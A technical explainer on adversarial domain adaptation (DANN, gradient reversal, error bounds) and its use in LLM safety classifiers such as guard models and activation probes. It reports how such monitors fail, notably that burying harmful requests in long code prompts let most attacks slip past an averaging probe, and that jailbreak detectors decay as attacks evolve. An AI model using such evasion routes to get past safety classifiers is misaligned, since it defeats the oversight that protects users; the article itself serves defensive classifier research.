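# Adversarial domain adaptation (DANN and its successors) and its use in safety classifiers

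## What is domain adaptation, and why would a safety classifier need it?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data that must work on another. The standard example is a spam filter trained on one person's email that must sort a stranger's. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled examples of the first kind of data but only unlabelled examples of the second. Adversarial methods for this problem build on the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of 2016. They train a network to turn inputs into internal features that a second network cannot use to predict which kind of data an input came from.

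Companies that offer large language models face this problem when they use classifiers to flag misuse, such as a request for malware or a prompt designed to make the model break its rules (a jailbreak). Developers train these safety classifiers on attacks they have collected or written themselves. Real users write differently, use other languages and pick up new tricks. A company may also log far more of their prompts than anyone could label.

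### Guard models and probes

A classifier maps an input to a label. For a safety classifier, the input is a prompt, a model's response or both, and the label is usually harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels in a training set. In most cases the output is a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the prompt or sends it for further review.

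Many safety classifiers are guard models, which *GLiGuard* (2026) describes as dedicated classifiers that check prompts and responses against a safety policy before or after generation. Guard models work from the text alone, and most are fine-tuned language models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard from its Llama-2-7B model, and WildGuard is based on Mistral-7B.

A probe is much smaller and takes a different input: the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes for each token (word or word fragment) as it processes a prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design, if $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ of a prompt with $n$ tokens, the probe's score is

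$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. Kramár and colleagues put their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the classifier.

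### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Suppose that a guard model checks 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Some papers report the complement, called the miss rate or false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here only 90 of 189, or 48%, because harmless prompts are so much more common. Safe responses were also more common in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), where a guard model checked 29,053 responses, 16.6% of them unsafe. It wrongly flagged 1,482 and missed 360, although its false positive rate (about 6%,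 calculated from these counts) was lower than its miss rate (about 7.5%).

Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes this trade-off in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

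AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it can make them look better than they are, because it averages over thresholds that no company would use. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier with an excellent AUC can still catch few attacks at a false positive rate that low.

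### How deployment data can differ from training data

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in a source domain, $p_S(x,y)$, and a target domain, $p_T(x,y)$. The source domain supplies the labelled training examples, and the target domain is where the classifier is used. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't measure this difference because it draws its test examples from the same datasets as the training examples. How much a shift matters, and whether unlabelled data can help, depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed.

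Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, while $p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$. For example, a prompt moderation classifier might be trained on tweets, while users send prompts several pages long with worked examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that OpenAI ran into this problem when it built its moderation classifier, as models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's own traffic.

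At DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained the averaging probe above on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of short attacks. When they buried attacks in very long prompts full of computer code, it missed 99.13%. The requests were just as harmful, but averaging over so many innocuous tokens diluted their effect on the score. A probe that took the highest score over short windows of text, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts. So a shift of this sort does not always call for domain adaptation, because sometimes the problem is the classifier's architecture.

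*Label shift* is a change in how common each class is, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, while the distribution of prompts within each class stays the same. For example, half of the training prompts might be harmful, compared with one in several thousand in deployment. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, the guard in the table would catch 360 of the 400 harmful prompts in a million and raise 9,996 false alarms. Only about one flag in 29 would be right, even though the guard's recall and false positive rate are unchanged. The mix of classes in training also affects how a guard classifies prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard model more permissive on borderline cases.

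In the remaining case, the relation between input and label changes, $p_S(y|x) \neq p_T(y|x)$, which researchers call *concept shift*. For example, a request for erotic fiction breaks one company's policy and is allowed under another's. Concept shift is a practical problem in safety work because public datasets follow conflicting policies, as the Qwen team complains. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI's classifier scored higher in every comparison on test data labelled under OpenAI's own scheme, while Perspective scored higher on four of the five categories in Jigsaw's data, though some categories in the two schemes matched only roughly.

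Real shifts mix these cases. A new jailbreak technique changes what harmful prompts look like, $p(x|y)$, and its popularity may also change the share of prompts that are harmful. The survey *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) lists the change in $p(x|y)$ separately, as conditional shift.

Unlabelled target data reveal covariate shift directly. They are useless against pure concept shift, where the inputs look exactly as they did before and only the right answers have changed. Label shift falls in between. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) holds that it, too, requires labelled data from both domains, which seems too strict. If prompts within each class really do look the same, the share of traffic that a guard flags is

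$$q = \pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of harmful prompts and FPR the false positive rate. The guard in the table flags 1.89% of its traffic, and solving for $\pi$ gives back the correct 1%. At 0.04% the method becomes fragile, because a tiny mistake about the false positive rate swamps the answer.

### What unsupervised domain adaptation may use

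*KinGDOM* (2020), a paper on classifying the sentiment of texts, defines domain adaptation in the usual way. The developer has labelled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from the source domain and unlabelled inputs $x_j$ from the target domain, and wants a classifier that does well on the target. Both domains share the same set of possible labels. Taken strictly, this definition rules out any use of target labels before the final test. A team that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best score on labelled target examples has used target labels, even if it trained none of them on those labels. OpenAI's 2022 project began in this setting, with about 90,000 labelled public examples and 100,000 unlabelled texts from production traffic.

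In domain generalisation, the developer trains a classifier on several labelled domains and hopes it will work on a new one, without having any examples from that domain, labelled or unlabelled, during training. In test-time adaptation, the developer trains the classifier first, and it then adjusts to the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment, usually without going back to the source data. This means the classifier has not yet adjusted to a new attack when the first users try it.

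Fine-tuning on labelled target data is the baseline to compare domain adaptation against. Later in OpenAI's project, Markov and colleagues had labels for 60,000 production texts. Adding these to the public and synthetic data improved the ranking of harmful content more than adversarial adaptation with the 100,000 unlabelled texts did in seven of eight categories. The exception was extremely graphic violence. But labelling takes time and money, and there are no labelled examples yet of an attack that appeared last week.

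### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The adversaries in "adversarial domain adaptation" are two networks that the developer trains against each other, with no outsider involved. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) traces the idea to image generation, where one network learns to produce fake pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. In domain adaptation, a domain classifier learns to predict from the features whether an input came from the source or the target domain, while a feature extractor learns to produce features that prevent it from telling the two apart. Adversarial alignment is a convenient name for this process.

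In computer security, the adversary is a hostile person, and an adversarial example is an input that person has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, for instance by putting spaces between the letters of a slur. Markov and colleagues use "adversarial" in both senses in consecutive sections of their paper. "Adversarial training" also often means training on adversarial examples. *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) combines this with adversarial alignment, which is a separate technique. A feature extractor can completely prevent the domain classifier from telling the domains apart and still be easy for an attacker to fool, because adversarial alignment does not train it against attacks.

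### Three pairs of domains that a safety team could set up

Safety teams often train classifiers on examples written by language models, because real attacks are rare. A classifier trained this way may not work as well on real attacks. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), two detectors that relied on features learned from synthetic conversations had an AUC of 0.49 or less on attacks written by people, which is no better than guessing. Performance can also depend on which model wrote the examples. A commercial safety service tested in *SITO* (2026) had a recall of 93.6% on cases written by Claude and 67.9% on cases written by Qwen, although the Qwen figure is based on only 28 harmful cases. However, Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data without domain adaptation, and their final system, which adds probes, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.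 This is good evidence that false alarms were rare, but little evidence of how many attacks the system missed in that traffic.

The unlabelled data for this pair are the provider's logs. Outsiders usually can't access these for privacy reasons, so they use public collections such as WildChat. Logs are plentiful but nearly all harmless. At the rate that Markov and colleagues measured, about 40 in 100,000 random prompts involve self-harm. If half of the training set is harmful, the proportion of harmful examples differs greatly between the training set and the logs. This extreme label shift can make feature matching counterproductive.

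*From older attacks to newer ones.* *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% in nine months. The miss rate rose even with attackers who, the paper assumes, did not know about the detector.

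For a safety classifier, the unlabelled data are the prompts received since training. They include a new attack only after somebody has used it. Jailbreaks copied from a forum do not count as unlabelled, because the team already knows from the source that they are jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own predictions and cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is also unsupervised domain adaptation, but without domain-adversarial training, and a more elaborate method would need to outperform it to justify the extra work.

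*From one language to another.* Unlabelled text is easiest to find for this pair, at least in the larger languages. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) took an encoder (a network that turns text into vectors) that had already learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages and fine-tuned it on safety data in 13 of them. They offer the result as a guard model for all 100. The fine-tuning uses no text from the other 87, so that step is closer to domain generalisation. The non-English tests in their six main benchmarks are machine translations. They also ran the guard on multilingual benchmarks that include naturally collected text, but for most of these they could not compare it directly with other guard models, which support fewer languages.

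Ordinary text is also a poor substitute for prompts, and even unlabelled harmful prompts are scarce in small languages, so developers tend to translate the data they have. The Qwen team translated its safety data into 15 further languages, and according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), multilingual guard models in general rely heavily on machine translation from English. Translated examples keep their labels, so a team can train on them in the normal way, but they still differ from what people type. Training data in many languages also does not guarantee similar results across them. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* was trained on a dataset in 17 languages, and it missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

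## How does a domain-adversarial neural network learn?

Two groups developed the method independently. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to classify product reviews as positive or negative (*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, 2014). Ganin and Lempitsky trained deep networks to recognize images (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, 2015). The two groups then wrote a joint paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016), which kept the 2014 paper's name for the method, DANN.

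An ordinary classifier learns to use any feature that helps it classify the source data. If a language model wrote the harmful training prompts, a guard model may rely on that model's stock phrases, which real attackers don't use. DANN adds a penalty for features that reveal which domain an input came from, so the network has to distinguish the classes by other features.

### Three parts and one batch

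The feature extractor $G_f$ produces a feature vector, and the label classifier $G_y$ uses it to predict the class, for example harmful or harmless. Together they form an ordinary neural network split at some layer. DANN adds a domain classifier $G_d$, which takes the same features as input.

Training proceeds in small batches. For their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128, half from each domain:

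| | 64 source examples | 64 target examples | Answers it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | yes | yes | none of its own |
| Label classifier | yes | no | class labels |
| Domain classifier | yes | yes | domain labels (0 for source, 1 for target) |

The domain labels need no manual annotation, because the developer knows which dataset each example came from. The target examples affect the label classifier only indirectly, by changing the features it receives. After training, the developer can discard the domain classifier, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

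The domain classifiers were small. Most image experiments used two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and those that started from handwritten digits used a single hidden layer of 100 units to save time. Ganin and colleagues admit that these choices were arbitrary.

### The objective

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For both classifiers in DANN, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. A domain classifier that always assigns a probability of 0.5 to each domain has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per example, and one that is confident and right has a loss near zero.

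Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ be the parameters of the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier. Write $L_y$ for the label loss and $L_d$ for the domain loss, with a bar for an average over all source examples ($S$) or all target examples ($T$). The objective is

$$E = \bar L_y^{S} - \lambda\left(\bar L_d^{S} + \bar L_d^{T}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the alignment weight. The label loss depends on $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$, and the domain loss on $\theta_f$ and $\theta_d$. Training looks for a saddle point of $E$, which is a set of values $\theta_f^*$, $\theta_y^*$ and $\theta_d^*$ such that, for all other values of the parameters,

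$$E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d) \;\le\; E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d^*) \;\le\; E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d^*).$$

The domain loss enters $E$ with a minus sign, so maximizing $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimizing $E$ over $\theta_f$ trains the feature extractor to raise the domain loss and lower the label loss. At a saddle point, neither side can improve its objective by changing only its own parameters.

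If the features of the two domains had the same distribution, no domain classifier could do better than chance. An error bound from 2006 gives reason to hope that a label classifier that works on the source features would then also work on the target features.

One way to look for a saddle point is to take turns: train the domain classifier until it stops improving, then train the rest of the network, and repeat. Ajakan and colleagues considered this but found that it was enough to update everything at once, in small steps. For each part, the gradient says how fast a loss rises as a parameter increases, and the update moves the parameter the other way by a step size $\mu$. In Ganin and Lempitsky's version the three updates are

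$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

The 2016 paper also multiplies the domain classifier's step by $\lambda$, as the objective strictly implies. In its image experiments, however, it sets that factor to 1 so that a small $\lambda$ doesn't slow the domain classifier's learning.

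### The gradient reversal layer

Only the minus sign in the first update is unusual. Neural network software minimizes a sum of losses and finds the gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the output to the input. If a developer added the domain loss to the label loss, the feature extractor would learn to help the domain classifier, and the features of the two domains would move apart.

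Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer has no parameters to learn. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$:

$$R_\lambda(f) = f, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{df} = -\lambda I.$$

No real function has both properties, since the derivative of the identity is $I$, and the paper calls $R_\lambda$ a "pseudo-function". But software lets a programmer define the forward and backward steps separately. All layers after the reversal then learn to lower the domain loss, and all layers before it learn to raise it. The whole training loop is short:

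```
for each training step:
    p      = share of training completed, from 0 to 1
    lam    = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
    xs, ys = 64 source examples with their labels
    xt     = 64 target examples without labels

    fs, ft = G_f(xs), G_f(xt)
    loss_y = label_loss(G_y(fs), ys)
    loss_d = domain_loss(G_d(reverse(fs, lam)), 0)
           + domain_loss(G_d(reverse(ft, lam)), 1)

    backpropagate loss_y + loss_d
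    move every parameter one step against its gradient
```

The two main papers put $\lambda$ in different places. In the 2015 paper, the layer multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, as above. In the 2016 paper, it multiplies the gradient by $-1$, and $\lambda$ is a weight on the domain loss. The 2016 formula for the combined loss also seems to contain a sign error, because it both subtracts the domain loss and reverses its gradient. Taken literally, it would train the domain classifier to be wrong and the feature extractor to separate the domains. The 2015 formula correctly adds the two losses.

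The gradient reversal layer has changed little since it was introduced. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same objective and reversal to identify radioactive materials, with $\kappa$ in place of $\lambda$.

### One update by hand

Take a single parameter of the feature extractor. Suppose that the gradient of the label loss is 0.30 and the gradient of the domain loss is 0.50, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a step size of 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The reversal layer turns 0.50 into $-0.10$, and the parameter moves by

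$$-0.1 \times (0.30 - 0.2 \times 0.50) = -0.020.$$

An ordinary network would have moved it by $-0.030$. With the domain loss added at the same weight but without gradient reversal, the step would have been $-0.040$.

For a small step, each loss changes by about its gradient times the step. The label loss therefore falls by 0.006, compared with 0.009 in ordinary training, and the domain loss falls by 0.010, compared with 0.015. This update still makes the two domains slightly easier to tell apart, because at $\lambda = 0.2$ the label loss outweighs the penalty.

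If $\lambda$ is raised to 0.6, the two terms cancel and the parameter doesn't move. At $\lambda = 1$ it moves by $+0.020$, which raises the domain loss by 0.010 and the label loss by 0.006. This step makes the domains harder to distinguish but loses some accuracy on the source. The two aims don't always conflict. If the domain gradient were $-0.50$, the parameter would move by $-0.040$ at $\lambda = 0.2$, which would both improve the labelling and make the domains harder to distinguish.

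### Why the alignment weight starts near zero

In the image experiments, $\lambda$ rises from 0 towards 1 over the course of training. If $p$ is the share of training completed, then

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+\exp(-\gamma p)} - 1, \qquad \gamma = 10.$$

This gives 0 at the start of training, 0.46 after 10%, 0.76 after 20% and 0.99 after 50%. The value of 0.2 in the worked example occurs after about 4%.

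The gradient reversal strength starts near zero because the domain classifier starts with random weights. The classifier's first gradients contain little information about how the domains differ, so reversing them would only change the features at random. Starting near zero gives the classifier time to learn before it affects the feature extractor. Ganin and Lempitsky did not tune the schedule, so $\gamma = 10$ is not an optimized value.

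Ajakan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed throughout each run. They tried nine values between 0.01 and 1 for the product reviews and set $\lambda$ to 6 for a toy problem. The right value depends on the data, and choosing it without target labels is hard.

### When the domain classifier is too strong or too weak

The feature extractor learns about the difference between the domains only from the domain classifier's gradient, which can fail in two ways.

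A domain classifier that is too strong gives the feature extractor almost no gradient. Let $q$ be the probability the classifier assigns to the correct domain. Its loss is $-\ln q$, and the gradient it sends back is proportional to $1-q$. This factor is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $q = 0.99$, which is fifty times smaller. The signal is therefore weakest when the domains are easiest to tell apart, which is when the feature extractor has the most to correct. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a problem early in training, when the domain classifier quickly becomes accurate and the gradient vanishes.

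The usual remedy comes from image generation. The developer trains the feature extractor on the domain loss with swapped labels instead of reversing the gradient, so that source counts as target and target as source. The factor in the gradient is then $q$ instead of $1-q$, so the gradient is large when the domain classifier is confident and right. Ganin and Lempitsky reported in an earlier preprint of their paper that they tried this and saw no significant improvement. Tzeng and colleagues warn that it can make training oscillate if the features of both domains are changing, because the domain classifier can respond by flipping all its predictions. Their own method keeps the source features fixed.

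A domain classifier that is too weak is harder to notice, because its accuracy drops to 50%, as it also does when the features match. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. The paper used gradient reversal to remove information about tweet writers' race, gender and age from the features of text classifiers. These attributes are not domains in the usual sense, but the mechanism is the same.

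In the experiment on race, where the main task was to predict sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without gradient reversal, accuracy was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information about race but not all of it. It removed very little information about gender, for which a new classifier reached 58.5%, compared with 60.1% without reversal.

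They also tried to strengthen the adversary with hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, higher values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed everything. With $\lambda$ above 5, training on the main task became unstable, and its accuracy never rose above 50%. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's features, cites this work as a reason to prefer linear methods, which a developer applies after training.

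Ganin and Lempitsky suggest judging the success of adaptation from two numbers: the error on the source, which should be low, and the error of the domain classifier, which should be high. After Elazar and Goldberg's result, the second number needs a check. A developer can freeze the features, train a new domain classifier on half of the examples and measure its error $\epsilon$ on the other half. The papers on DANN report this as the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance,

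$$\hat d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1-2\epsilon),$$

which is 0 when the new classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. An accuracy of 56% corresponds to 0.24. The result still depends on the kind of classifier, and a low distance measured with a linear one doesn't rule out that a larger network could separate the domains.

### The original results, 2014 to 2016

Ajakan and colleagues tested DANN on a toy problem. The source data were 300 labeled points in the plane, forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data were a second, unlabeled sample of the same kind, rotated by 35 degrees. A plain network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points. DANN, also with 15 hidden units, classified both sets without error. The plain network used hidden units that also picked up the angle of rotation, and such units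 were largely absent from DANN.

The product review experiment is the closest of the three main ones to a text moderation task. The classifier predicts whether an Amazon review of a book, DVD, electronics product or kitchen appliance gave more than three stars. Each review is represented by a vector of 5,000 numbers for single words and word pairs. There are twelve tests, one for each ordered pair of product types, and each uses 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The baselines are a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard simple classifier, and the same network without the domain classifier.

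Ganin and colleagues report that DANN beat the plain network on nine of the twelve pairs, tied on one and lost on two. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method. But its average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the plain network and 76.0% for the SVM. The largest gain over the plain network was 2.2 points, from DVDs to electronics, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, from books to electronics. Each test set had only 3,000 to 6,000 reviews, which gives each accuracy a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so most of the differences on individual pairs could be due to chance.

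The 2014 paper found a similar gain on the same data, with an average error of 23.4% for DANN and 23.7% for the plain network. It used 100 labelled target reviews to choose the settings of every method, which strict unsupervised adaptation does not allow. The 2016 paper instead chose settings with a procedure that needs no target labels.

Both papers also ran the three methods on features from an older technique, the marginalized stacked denoising autoencoder (mSDA). It uses unlabelled reviews from both domains and learns to reconstruct a review from a corrupted copy. Average accuracies in the 2016 paper were:

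| | Plain network | DANN | Gain from DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 76.1% | 76.3% | 0.2 points |
| mSDA features | 80.3% | 81.3% | 1.0 points |

Learning better features from unlabelled text improved the plain network by about four points, several times as much as DANN added to either set of features. The mSDA features also had a *higher* proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance than the original ones, meaning the domains were easier to tell apart, yet the classifier did better on the target. Both papers acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory behind DANN. Running DANN on top of mSDA lowered the distance again and improved the classifier a little more.

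The Office dataset has photographs of 31 kinds of object from three sources: Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Because its largest domain has only 2,817 images, Ganin and colleagues started from AlexNet, an image network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. When the network was adapted from Amazon to webcam images, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0%. The best competing method, which matches the averages of the features, scored 68.5%. The other two pairs left little room for improvement. DANN raised accuracy from 96.1% to 96.4% for SLR to webcam, and from 97.8% to 99.2% for webcam to SLR.

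In this experiment, the network adapted to all of the unlabelled target images, including the ones researchers then tested it on. This protocol was common for Office, but it suits a fixed set of images better than a stream of prompts, where the classifier has to judge prompts written after it was trained.

**Digits and road signs.** The largest gains came from images in which the two domains looked different but showed the same things. One target, MNIST-M, consists of the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset blended into patches of colour photographs. Two other tests went from computer-generated images to real ones, with house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and German road signs (GTSRB) as targets. The baselines were the same network with no adaptation and subspace alignment, an older method that maps the main directions of variation in one domain onto those in the other. A network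 trained on target labels served as an upper limit. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Source → target | No adaptation | Subspace alignment | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25 | 56.90 | 76.66 | 95.96 |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.74 | 86.44 | 91.09 | 92.20 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90 | 59.32 | 73.85 | 99.42 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.00 | 81.65 | 88.65 | 99.80 |

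DANN beat subspace alignment on all four pairs, even though the researchers had tuned subspace alignment on the target test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. DANN closed 43% to 80% of the gap between no adaptation and training on target labels. The 80% is for synthetic house numbers, where the gap was only 5.5 points. For road signs, the most complex of these tasks, DANN cut the error rate from 21% to about 11%, but a network trained on target labels had an error rate of 0.2%.

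These are single figures without error bars, and they seem to depend a good deal on the details of training. DANN improved accuracy on the SVHN-to-MNIST task by 12 points in the preprint and 19 in the published paper.

DANN failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. The network got about 25% of the house numbers right without adaptation and did no better with it. Ganin and Lempitsky think this is because MNIST is much less varied. A network trained only on clean handwritten digits produces very different features for house numbers, while a network trained on house numbers already produces overlapping features for the two datasets.

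## Why should matching features reduce errors on the target?

DANN has a theoretical justification. A classifier's error on the target cannot exceed the sum of three quantities, and matching features should lower one of them. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the first version of this bound. They also proposed learning features that minimize it directly, which the inventors of DANN did eight years later. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected a mistake in the theorem, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard form:

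$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \eta.$$

Here $R_T(h)$ and $R_S(h)$ are the shares of target and source examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. The middle term measures the difference between the two domains that classifiers of the same type as $h$ can detect. The last term, $\eta$, is the ideal joint error, which is small if a single classifier of that type does well on both domains.

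### The divergence and the ideal joint error

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers that training could produce, for example all linear classifiers on a given set of features. For two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$, let $R_S(h,h')$ be the share of source inputs on which they disagree, and $R_T(h,h')$ the share of target inputs on which they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels.

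An obvious way to compare two domains is to find the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. But no finite sample is enough to estimate this difference for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could ever be affected by. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only sets on which two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| R_S(h,h') - R_T(h,h') \big|.$$

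The divergence lies between 0 and 2. Suppose that $\mathcal{H}$ contains only classifiers that flag every prompt above some length. Classifiers with cutoffs at 100 and 200 words disagree on the prompts in between. If 30% of source prompts and 10% of target prompts fall in that range, the divergence is at least $2 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.4$. A change of topic that doesn't affect the distribution of prompt lengths doesn't increase the divergence.

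The ideal joint error is

$$\eta = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_S(h) + R_T(h) \big],$$

and $h^*$ is the classifier that reaches it. (The original papers write $\lambda$ for $\eta$.) If two companies' policies give opposite labels to a kind of prompt that makes up 20% of both domains and looks the same in each, every classifier gets those prompts wrong in one domain or the other, and $\eta$ is at least 0.2.

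### The proof

Disagreement obeys a triangle inequality. If $h$ gives an input the wrong label, then either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ on that input or $h^*$ is wrong too. Applying this to the target, and later to the source, gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_T(h) &\le R_T(h^*) + R_T(h,h^*) \\
&\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \\
&\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h) + R_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \\
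&= R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \eta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source. By definition, the two differ by at most half the divergence. The third line uses the triangle inequality again, because $h$ and $h^*$ can only disagree on a source input if at least one of them is wrong about it.

The second line of the 2006 theorem mistakenly used the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which compares how often a single classifier outputs 1 in each domain. But usually no single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Ganin and colleagues still quote the 2006 form to motivate DANN.

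### How a domain classifier estimates the divergence

Suppose that a domain classifier $g$ outputs 0 for source and 1 for target, and that a developer tests it on equal numbers of both. Its error $e$ is the average of two shares: source examples that it assigns to the target, and target examples that it assigns to the source. So

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Pr\nolimits_S(g=1) + 1 - \Pr\nolimits_T(g=1)\big], \qquad \Pr\nolimits_T(g=1) - \Pr\nolimits_S(g=1) = 1-2e.$$

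The best domain classifier in a class picks out the set of inputs whose probability differs most between the domains, among all the sets that the class can represent. Doubling the difference gives $2(1-2e)$, the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance of the previous section, or proxy distance for short. Putting it in place of the divergence turns the bound into $R_S(h) + (1-2e) + \eta$. For a guard model with a source error of 0.04:

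| Error of the domain classifier | Proxy distance | Half of it | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 + η |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 + η |

The first bound is almost uninformative, since flipping a coin gives an error of 0.5. The second would be useful if $\eta$ were small. If adversarial alignment could move a guard from the first row to the second without raising its source error or $\eta$, the bound on its target error would fall by 0.70.

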